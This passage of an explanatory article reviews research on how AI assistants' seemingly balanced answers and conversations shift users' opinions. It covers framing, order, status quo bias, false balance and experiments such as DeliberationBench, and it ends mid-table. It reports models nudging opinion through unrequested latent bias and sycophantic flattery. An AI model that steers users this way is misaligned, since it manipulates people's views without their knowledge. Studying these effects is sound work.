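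The organisers of deliberative polls answer that people who disagree vet the briefing, and that neutral fact-checkers take questions during the event. This is a good safeguard against errors and omissions, but somebody still has to choose the proposals. The people vetting a briefing can also agree that it is fair without knowing which of its arguments participants have already heard, and therefore which way it will move their opinions.

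A second objection is that people who agree to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers may be more willing to change their minds than people who decline. The organisers of America in One Room recruited from a nationally representative panel, and random sampling gives a far better cross-section than an open invitation, but the people they invited could still decline. The comparison group doesn't remove this problem, because its members only had to fill in surveys.

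Participants might also go along with their group. To prevent this, organisers hold no votes, keep the final survey confidential, and train moderators to hide their own views. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 polls and found that groups did not routinely become more uniform or more extreme, or move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* likewise found no sign of the usual small-group polarization in a field experiment on US fiscal policy that randomly assigned people to groups.

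These studies address the worry about small groups fairly well. They are less helpful on the briefing and the expert panels, which every group shares. A slant in either would move all the groups in the same direction, so comparing groups would not reveal it.

### Ethics classes on eating meat

University ethics teachers often present opposing arguments and leave students to decide. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested whether this changes what students think and do. Singer, who is famous for his arguments for vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

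The 1,143 students in the analysis came from four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that eating meat is wrong because the pleasure of its taste cannot justify the suffering of farmed animals. They could also watch an 11-minute film promoting vegetarianism. They had no assigned reading on the other side, but teaching assistants then led a 50-minute discussion of the arguments for and against. The remaining students did the same with an article on giving to charity.

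In a survey about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus restaurant receipts, available for 495 students, showed a change in behaviour too. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers also gave students a $10 restaurant voucher as a second test of behaviour, and found no difference between the groups. Only a third of students used the voucher, and 10% of the users in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan meal.

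The discussion leader may have mattered a good deal. All the teaching assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% under one teaching assistant to 59% under another, even though everyone had the same reading.

The charity classes show that an argument doesn't always move people toward its conclusion. These students read an argument that spending on luxuries is wrong, yet they were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

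Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants. This time only half the discussion groups saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, and the film made no detectable difference. The survey had no comparison group, so something other than the class may have caused part of this rise. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among students who took the class and hardly changed among those who did not. The fall was about as large among students with non-vegetarian assistants. Among students who did not see the film, it was smaller, from 30% to 25%, and only just statistically significant. Purchase records were available for only 113 of the students who took the class, too few to determine how much the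 film mattered.

Other studies have found similar effects with more one-sided material. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, showed people in Britain a video of about 40 minutes on the environmental costs of animal farming. In the first experiment, 73% of those who watched it used a café voucher for a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of those who watched a film about renewable energy. That experiment had only 39 participants, and its advertisements had mentioned sustainability, which may have attracted people who already cared about it. In a second experiment with 102 students, about 20% of those who saw a video on animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, while nobody in the comparison group did. Hankins and colleagues also cite studies in which teaching changed attitudes or intentions but not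 diets.

None of this tests a fully balanced explanation. In the Riverside studies, discussing objections did not cancel the effect of a one-sided reading, but nobody knows what would have happened if students had also read an equally good defence of eating meat. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected any shift to go that way. They thought students might move in both directions on a more contentious question. The studies are therefore most relevant to moral questions where most people who examine the arguments find one side's stronger.

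### Patient decision aids

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites for people who face a medical choice. They describe the benefits and harms of each option, including doing nothing, and help patients work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. They are meant to inform patients without steering them. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed them repeatedly since 2003.

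The aids do change what patients choose. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the Cochrane review, compared people who used an aid with people who received usual care. Those who used an aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result of borderline statistical significance. They were also about 12% less likely to have a PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer, and about 65% more likely to start a new diabetes medication. For most other screening decisions, the aids made no difference.

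A likely explanation is that patients start out with mistaken expectations. If most overestimate how much an operation will help them, accurate figures will reduce demand for it. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024), the latest version, covers 209 trials with 107,698 adults and supports part of this explanation. Patients who used an aid were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and they scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests.

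A primary outcome in the review is whether informed patients choose the option that fits what matters most to them. Which option they choose is a secondary outcome, and the review doesn't treat a change in uptake as a success or a fault in itself. Suppose fewer people have a knee replacement after using an aid. The aid has worked if those who decline understand the likely benefit and care more about avoiding surgery, but it has failed if they decline because it exaggerated the risks, even if the number of operations is the same in both cases.

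In 21 trials, people who used a decision aid were 75% more likely than those given usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in this figure because few of the trials it reviewed measured that outcome. The aids did not increase regret. Usual care ranged from general information to nothing, so the benefit over a good leaflet may be smaller than the average.

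This standard would be unreliable for measuring influence on values, because it compares patients' choices with what they say is important to them, and the aids also help them decide what is important. If an exercise nudged a patient to care more about avoiding surgery and she then declined an operation, her choice would count as a success because it matched her stated values, and the influence would go undetected.

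### Where an AI assistant differs

In each of these practices, average views or choices moved after people considered more than one side, and the direction depended on the topic. Practitioners generally defend such shifts by pointing to how they came about, such as whether opponents vetted the briefing or whether the patient understood the risks. Many of their results would fail the standard of equal effect, which requires that the average not move at all.

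An assistant lacks some of the safeguards behind those defences. A committee can read a poll's briefing before anyone uses it, and researchers can test a decision aid in a trial. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so its developer can inspect only a sample. The user also reads the answer alone, without fellow citizens who disagree or experts to question. The results may still be similar, since Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots tended to shift opinion in the same directions as deliberative polls on the same proposals.

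A lean in a single AI model can also affect more people than one teacher's, because it can recur in every conversation. The assistants at Riverside differed widely in how their students ended up thinking, but such differences partly cancel out across thousands of classrooms. In other respects a user is freer than a student, since no grade depends on the conversation and she can leave whenever she likes.

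The test for decision aids is also harder to apply to politics. A patient decides mainly for herself, so her choice is largely justified if it fits her values. But a law on assisted dying applies to everyone, including people who never asked an assistant about it. Even if every user ended up with the opinion that best fitted her values, the assistant could still have changed which law passed.

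## How selection, wording and order tilt an answer that gives both sides

Anyone explaining a contested question has to decide what to leave out, what to call things and where to begin. These choices can slant an answer even if every sentence is true and both sides get the same number of words. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines on using chatbots in public decisions, covers any use where a chatbot's selection of material, framing or emphasis might affect a decision, for instance by changing whose interests seem most important.

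### Positions and arguments

An answer on assisted dying might begin, "Some people want to legalise assisted dying, and others want to keep it illegal." It might instead begin, "Some people want assisted dying for anyone who is suffering unbearably, some only for the dying, and others for nobody." Both openings are accurate, but a law like Oregon's, which covers only the dying, is at one end of the range in the first and in the middle in the second. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson found that people chose a product more often when it fell between two others. Mentioning a more radical position could therefore make a moderate reform more attractive, even if hardly any readers support the radical one. The effect is probably weaker on moral questions, where many people already have firm views.

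The choice of arguments can also tilt an answer. An answer about assisted dying could mention that "opponents fear that sick people will feel pressure to die", or that "opponents believe nobody may deliberately end a human life". If Oregon's safeguards come next, they address the fear of pressure but have no bearing on the belief about killing. An answer that mentions only the fear of pressure would therefore include a reply to its only objection, leaving the case for legalisation unchallenged.

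### Wording and framing

A writer could say that "Oregon lets dying patients ask for medical aid in dying" or that "Oregon lets dying patients ask for help to commit suicide". Both sentences describe the same act, although Oregon's law specifies that such a death is not legally a suicide. In Gallup's *U.S. Support for Euthanasia Hinges on How It's Described* (2013), 70% of Americans thought the law should let doctors end an incurable patient's life by painless means, but only 51% thought it should let doctors help such a patient commit suicide. More people supported the bigger step, in which the doctor performs the final act, so the word "suicide" probably accounts for much of the gap.

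Framing includes emphasis and context as well as single words. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the framing of ordinary AI answers affects readers. Their 1,912 American participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each person read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants then gave opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

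| Summaries | Average opinion | Effect size d, compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o with a liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with a conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All the summaries were factually accurate, but GPT-4o's default ones moved opinion in the liberal direction, about as far from the Wikipedia average as a deliberately conservative framing moved it the other way. Shu and colleagues attribute this to latent bias, meaning a lean that nobody asked for in the prompt.

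The shift was only a tenth of a point, and it came from two events and one older model with instructions to act as a "historian and teacher". Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events also had a liberal framing without that instruction, but they did not test how those summaries affected readers.

The difference was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, which could be because a small effect is harder to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result.

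Wikipedia is also a debatable standard of neutrality. The experiment shows that the two sources led to different opinions, but not which source was closer to neutral. It had no group that read nothing, so both sources may have moved readers in the same direction.

### The wording of the question

A much larger audit suggests that a model's lean depends on the issue and on how the user words the request. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Swedish texts shortly before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and policy briefs. They worded each request in three ways, calling the proposal a good idea, calling it a bad idea or doing neither. This produced 148,302 responses, nearly all usable. Another AI model classified how far each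 text favoured the proposal, and the researchers have not yet finished checking its classifications against human judgement.

When the request did not call the proposal good or bad, OpenAI's GPT model wrote mostly neutral or mixed texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on nine, and on 50 it mostly wrote texts arguing only in favour. Grok also took a more conservative line on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), it scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

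Bruinsma and colleagues found that all six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The measure may favour parties with milder positions. The researchers scored each party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal, so a neutral text, which scores 0, is closer to a party that mildly agrees than to one that strongly agrees.

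The results on gender show how much the wording of a request can matter. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which point in opposite political directions. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The models seem to have argued for whatever proposal they were given, and some of the supposedly neutral requests may have encouraged this. The paper's example, a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already calls for one side. The audit is therefore better evidence that models follow a user's wording than that they hold consistent political positions. It also covers writing tasks rather than explanations, which may give both sides more often.

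An assistant may also adjust its emphasis based on information about the user, so two people who ask the same question can get different sets of facts.

### Order and placement

The sentence "Legalisation would spare some patients suffering, but it would put others under pressure" leaves the reader thinking about pressure. Reversing the order to "Legalisation would put some patients under pressure, but it would spare others suffering" leaves the reader thinking about relief from suffering.

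A primacy effect is an advantage for whatever comes first, and a recency effect is an advantage for whatever comes last. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch gave people the same list of a person's traits in opposite orders, and those who read the good traits first formed a better impression of the person. Hämäläinen (2025) repeated the experiment with chatbots in *On Psychology of AI*.

With opposing arguments, the effect of order also depends on timing. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, presented people with both sides of a court case. When the two sides came back to back and people gave their opinion a week later, the first side had the advantage. When the sides came a week apart and people gave their opinion straight after the second, the second had the advantage. With no delay, order made little difference. Someone who reads a single AI answer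 gets both sides back to back, so the order may hardly matter at first but favour the first side a week later.

The effect of order also depends on how carefully people read. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener (1994) found that people gave more weight to the earlier message when the topic affected them personally and to the later one when it didn't. An answer that puts the case for legalisation first could therefore favour legalisation among patients and count against it among casual readers.

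Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the placement of AI summaries on a search page. They showed 2,004 people mock results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows the effect slanted summaries can have but provides little evidence about balanced ones.

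Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary by 0.25 standard deviations when it emphasised benefits and 0.27 when it emphasised harms, compared with those of people who saw no summary. Putting the summary at the top instead of in the middle added 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the increase for harms was statistically significant on its own. Placement made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries that emphasised benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, which is consistent with the novelty account, but the effect of harm summaries on attitudes did not follow this pattern.

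Order had a larger effect in an experiment on shopping. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to judge four products after reading the seller's description, an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The AI summary moved people's attitudes towards its conclusion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary.

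Reading the summary first mattered mostly when the summary was critical. In the researchers' statistical model, an unfavourable summary read first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a favourable one raised them by only 0.3. The seller's description had probably already made a good impression, which left less room for praise to raise ratings. Opinions about bin bags and dog leads are presumably easier to change than opinions about assisted dying, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of order effects in politics. But participants also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the AI summary had influenced them. If that holds more widely, asking users whether an answer changed their minds won't reliably reveal its influence.

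The order in which a source presents material can also affect a model's summary of it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews. About 6% of the summaries matched the beginning of the source noticeably more closely than the middle. A summary may therefore give more weight to whichever side the source presents first. The rate is low, but the models were small or old, and newer ones may behave differently.

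### Length

An answer can state the same objection to assisted dying briefly, as "opponents worry about pressure on patients", or in more detail, as "opponents worry that patients who are disabled, poor or afraid of burdening their families will feel pressure to die". The longer version is more vivid because readers can picture the patients, though it adds no new argument.

Adding arguments to one side can help or hurt it. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students who would not have to take the exam found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students who might have to take it, adding strong arguments made the case more persuasive and adding weak ones made it less so. Padding one side with weak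 arguments may therefore hurt it mainly among readers with the most at stake, and may help it among those with little at stake.

### The closing summary

Many balanced answers end with a summary of what the disagreement is about. If an answer on assisted dying ends with "It comes down to whether the safeguards work", it presents the question as a practical one, which a good safety record could settle in favour of legalisation. That record is irrelevant if the answer instead presents the question as a moral one, by ending with "It comes down to whether anyone may deliberately end a human life". Even a closing remark about trade-offs, which featured in the answers that Stray and colleagues most often found neutral, fits some views better than others, because someone who believes that killing is always wrong does not regard the question as a trade-off.

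Summaries can also hide how divided people are, or make a text sound more positive or negative than it was. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and others in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media threads as balanced. Alessa and colleagues classified the overall tone of sources and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral, and found that it differed in about 22% of cases. In the news interviews, most of these changes were from neutral to negative or from negative to neutral, so they may partly cancel out across many summaries.

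Such changes can affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summary framed the product more positively. But Alessa and colleagues found that when product reviews were summarized, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so that result may not be typical.

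Evidence on whether AI summaries are politically slanted is mixed. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, studied 20,344 news articles on five divisive US issues and found that summaries by several well-known models consistently favoured the Democrats, most strongly on gun control and healthcare. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries reduced political bias in news. Both findings could be right, since a summary may remove a partisan newspaper's loaded language and still select facts that suit one party.

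### What counts as normal

An answer also has to treat some state of affairs as the starting point. Where assisted dying is illegal, an assistant could ask whether the state should start letting doctors help dying patients end their lives, or whether it should go on prosecuting doctors who do. Answering one question answers the other, but "start" puts the burden of proof on supporters of legalisation, while "go on" puts it on opponents.

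People tend to prefer whatever they think already exists, which is called status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample of people read about a town layout that favoured walking and cycling over driving. They gave the same layout lower ratings if the description said it was planned than if it said it was already in place. This difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

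A chatbot can also lead more people to choose an option by presenting it as the current arrangement. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), this raised the share of people who chose one way of dividing a budget from 14% to 51%. It raised one option's share from 53% to 70% in a scenario about college jobs, but made no difference in another scenario.

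Models also tend to favour the status quo when users ask them for advice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test of this by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They wrote 24 policy dilemmas in which a climate measure conflicted with another goal, such as animal welfare or equality. One was about whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy, it advised against repealing it. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and put each version to six chatbots, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which gave 28,800 responses.

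The chatbots studied in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) recommended going ahead with 70% of existing plans but only 34% of new ones. Two newer models showed the same pattern, and differences between chatbots explained little of the variation. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this bias against new plans, so it may depend on the kind of question.

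Some caution about change is reasonable, because an existing policy has a track record and replacing it can be expensive. But the preference for existing policy was strong even when the stated costs and benefits were identical. The side it favours can also vary by place. On assisted dying, it would favour opponents where the practice is illegal and supporters in Oregon, where it is legal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a similar pattern, with models recommending doing nothing more often than people did in moral dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide. Users in these studies asked what to do, so a balanced explanation might show less of the bias. The bias could still appear if, for instance, the explanation lists the risks of changing the law and omits the harms of keeping it.

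### Equal space for unequal evidence

Giving both sides the same space is not enough to solve these problems. On a factual question, equal space can create false balance, the impression that experts are evenly divided when most agree. "Economists disagree about this policy" and "nearly all economists on the panel support this policy" may both be true of the same panel, but they suggest very different levels of agreement.

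Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed that reading one expert from each side can distort people's view of expert agreement even when they have the correct numbers. All participants saw how many experts on a panel supported each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less overall, and they distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

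Similar effects occur with news about health and climate. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had students read articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Those who read claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read only that there was no link. In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that false balance also weakened people's impression of the scientific consensus on climate change, but that a plain statement about the weight of the evidence helped to correct this effect. An assistant should therefore tell readers how strongly the evidence favours each side. Koehler's results suggest it should also avoid giving a rare dissenting view the same prominence as the consensus.

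Attempts to make a chatbot politically neutral can make false balance worse. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes Grok's explanation that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral" and that this could amplify minority views such as climate scepticism. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, and xAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the mechanism is plausible, because a developer who trains a model to treat both political camps alike may also train it to treat their factual claims alike.

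One way to avoid this is to judge facts and policies by different standards. *EcoEval*, a set of tests for how models handle climate change, scores accuracy and the correction of misconceptions separately from balance on climate policy. This separation is harder on assisted dying, where many arguments combine facts and values. For example, Canada has widened eligibility, but whether this shows that safeguards fail or that the right was at first too narrow depends on one's values.

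## What happens in a conversation with an assistant given no side to argue

The writer of a balanced answer chooses what to include, but in a conversation the user makes some of those choices. One person asking about assisted dying might spend ten minutes on Oregon's safeguards and never get to Canada, while another asks almost entirely about Canada. They learn different facts, even though the assistant would have described both places to either of them.

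A conversation also lets the assistant reply to objections. Someone who thinks doctors will miss signs of pressure on a patient can say so and get an answer, which a leaflet cannot provide. Answering a person's own reasons may matter more than the back-and-forth, since the single tailored message in Costello and colleagues' second experiment had most of the effect of a full conversation.

The assistant's questions and paraphrases can also steer the user. The question "Which safeguards would you want to see?" presupposes that some safeguards would be enough. If a user says she doesn't want her grandmother to feel like a nuisance, and the assistant replies that she has raised "the problem of coercion", it has replaced her worry about how old people feel with a problem that a doctor's check might solve.

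The assistant may also adapt to the user through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter them. A model that agreed with everyone would make supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed, so opinions would spread out but the average might not change. A model with a latent bias would instead move the average in one direction. Researchers can look for both patterns in non-directive conversations, in which the model has a topic but no position to defend. The model may mostly ask questions or answer the user's, so these conversations are not always balanced explanations.

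### Sixty-five proposals and six models

The *DeliberationBench* experiment used 65 proposals that Americans had already discussed in four deliberative polls between 2019 and 2023. Hewitt and colleagues therefore knew which way opinion on each proposal had moved among people who read balanced material and talked it over with fellow citizens. Twenty-nine of the proposals were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and the other 36 were about chatbots, including whether they should use people's past conversations to personalise their replies.

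Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one topic, had a conversation and rated them again. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), xAI (Grok 4), Meta (Llama 4 Scout) and DeepSeek (V3.1). For people in the main group, the text box already contained an editable opening message asking the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. The model's only other instruction was to keep its name and maker secret, so it behaved much as it would by default. These participants sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes, and 72% called the conversation enjoyable. The comparison group talked about travel.

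Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for US politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01), but Hewitt and colleagues found none in the travel group. The comparison with the travel group matters because extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer again, which could make any two before-and-after studies look alike. However, the travel group was only a third as large, so an association would have been harder to detect there. The 65 proposals also provide fewer than 65 independent tests because some of them overlap. Three, for instance, recommend ranked-choice voting for different elections.

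The match concerns direction, and it doesn't show that a ten-minute chat moves people as far as a weekend of deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the two work in the same way. A poll's briefing and a model's training data could also share a slant, and then both would move people in the same direction for a bad reason.

The six models had very similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues found a significant difference between them on only one of the twelve topics, US emissions targets, and it was no longer significant after correcting for running twelve tests. Users rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most counts, but these ratings did not correspond to any clear difference in influence. However, each combination of model and topic had only about 43 people in the main group, so the experiment could have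 missed moderate differences on particular topics, including the kind of gap that the Swedish audit found between Grok and the other models.

Opinions also spread out slightly. The standard deviation of ratings rose by 0.11 points on US politics and 0.10 on chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was significant compared with the same people's earlier answers, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so it may not have come from the conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed (+0.03), though it had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls.

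Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one reason the conversations did not bring people together, though they did not test it. Another possible reason is that the user controls the questions. A Republican at a deliberative poll hears Democrats' worries even if he wouldn't have asked, but in a private chat he may never ask about them.

### Why movement is not net influence

People's ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on US politics and 1.30 points on chatbots. These averages include movement in both directions and movement that would have happened anyway, so they don't measure net influence.

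Random variation alone could produce figures this large. Suppose nobody's opinion changes at all, but each rating a person gives varies randomly around her real view, with a standard deviation of s. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the average change between two ratings, ignoring direction, is:

average change = 2s ÷ √π ≈ 1.13s

Random variation in people's answers with a standard deviation of 0.83 points would produce an average change of 0.94 even if the assistant had no influence, and a standard deviation of 1.15 points would produce 1.30. Variation of about a point is normal on a scale from 0 to 10, especially for questions people have rarely considered, such as how predictable a chatbot should be.

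The conversations had some effect, since ratings changed significantly more in the main group than in the travel group. About 44% of the main group also said the chat had changed their views.

### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) estimated net influence on a single question in a British experiment, reported in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and answered again, while a comparison group recorded a short statement of their own views instead. In the non-directive condition, the researchers gave the model the topic and told it to keep its replies short and the conversation going. In the other two conditions, they also gave it a position to maintain if tenable, but did not ask it to persuade anyone.

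| Model's position | Shift compared with recording one's own views | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −1.29 to −0.64 |
| None (non-directive) | −0.37 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 |

The non-directive conversation moved people about 0.14 standard deviations towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, compared with people who had only recorded their own views. Average opinion shifted in that direction by 0.54 points in the non-directive condition and by 0.22 points in the comparison group, so the first figure alone would have overstated the model's influence.

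The estimate of −0.37 applies to someone who starts in the middle of the scale. In Frantzi and colleagues' model, the effect was stronger for people who began by thinking that feminism had gone too far. Someone who started at 8 would move by about −0.73, and someone who started at 2 would hardly move. This pattern is less certain than the average shift, because it was no longer significant when they used a different type of model. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, since agreeing with someone who started at 8 should have kept them there or pushed them higher.

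One explanation is a latent bias in GPT-4o, which seemed better at arguing for one side. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced new facts or examples in 98% of conversations and addressed the reasons given by 83% of the users who disagreed. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, those figures were 88% and 24%, and it more often hedged or changed the subject when users disagreed.

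But Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer strong, widely accepted arguments for "too far," in which case even an unbiased speaker would have less to say for that side. New information may also have played a part, since the model introduced facts or examples in 73% of non-directive conversations. Across the three conditions with a model, 47% of people said they had learned something new. The study cannot separate these explanations because it covered only one question and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

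The experiment also can't show how much the model's paraphrases contributed. Frantzi and colleagues looked for reframing, in which the model changes the meaning or apparent cause of what the user said, for instance by turning a personal remark into a political concept. They found it in about 98% of conversations, leaving almost none without it for comparison.

### Whether flattery changes minds

Sycophancy was nearly as common. Frantzi and colleagues defined it more by manner than by position. A conversation counted if it had at least two warning signs, such as constant praise, or challenges that the model softened or dropped when the user resisted. A model could therefore disagree with a user and still be sycophantic. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with a human coder on 18 of 19 test cases, classified 98% of non-directive conversations and 87% of the others as sycophantic.

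Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change. The average shift differed by only 0.05 points between conversations with and without it. Sycophancy could still make people on opposite sides more extreme without changing the average, so Frantzi and colleagues also tested whether the association depended on people's starting opinions. They found no significant evidence that it did, and the estimate pointed towards views becoming less extreme.

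This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, and three of those were non-directive. The average difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.54 to +0.44 points, a range that includes an effect as large as that of the whole non-directive conversation. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so the model may have flattered some kinds of people more than others, and those people may have been harder or easier to influence.

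People in sycophantic conversations felt more positive afterwards and rated the model's arguments as 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs on a scale from 0 to 10. They also found the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive, although their opinions had not moved detectably further.

### Voters in the 2024 election

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar drift on a question with more at stake. In the experiment, 935 registered American voters divided 100 points between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected presidential candidates. Of these voters, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but their replies leaned towards Biden, even in conversations with Trump supporters.

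After the conversations, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the writing group, the three models raised it by 1.5 to 2.3 points. Biden's lead in the simulated vote grew much more, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, because Potter and colleagues counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter. An undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 therefore added a whole vote to his side. About 24% of the undecided participants moved towards him. The growth in his lead shows how a small shift in opinion could matter in a close election, but it is a poor measure of how far people's views changed.

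A stronger lean did not always produce a larger effect. Llama 3, the model most favourable to Biden, shifted undecided voters the most, raising his share among them from 50 to 57 points. But it moved Trump supporters by less than one point, while the other two models moved them by more than three. Some Trump supporters complained of bias and became firmer in their support. Biden's supporters could not move much further towards him because they had given him 93 points on average at the start.

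These models are old, and the result may not extend beyond voters' opinions of two presidents. The experiment didn't establish whether the models' lean or something else about the conversations caused the shift. Among undecided voters, replies more favourable to Biden were associated with larger shifts towards him, which is consistent with the lean being the cause but doesn't prove it.

### When the model changes its position

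In another experiment, the model's stance shifted more than the participants' did. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to discuss one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o was instructed to begin by opposing each person's view, so it had a side to argue at the start. One version of the chatbot also received personal details, including age, occupation and opinions on related subjects. The comparison group read a statement against their own view and could search the web.

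Jiang and colleagues measured how far each side moved on a five-point scale, ignoring direction. To measure the model's movement, they asked it to rate its own position in light of the conversation.

| Condition | Average movement by people | Average movement by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement and web search | 0.75 | – |
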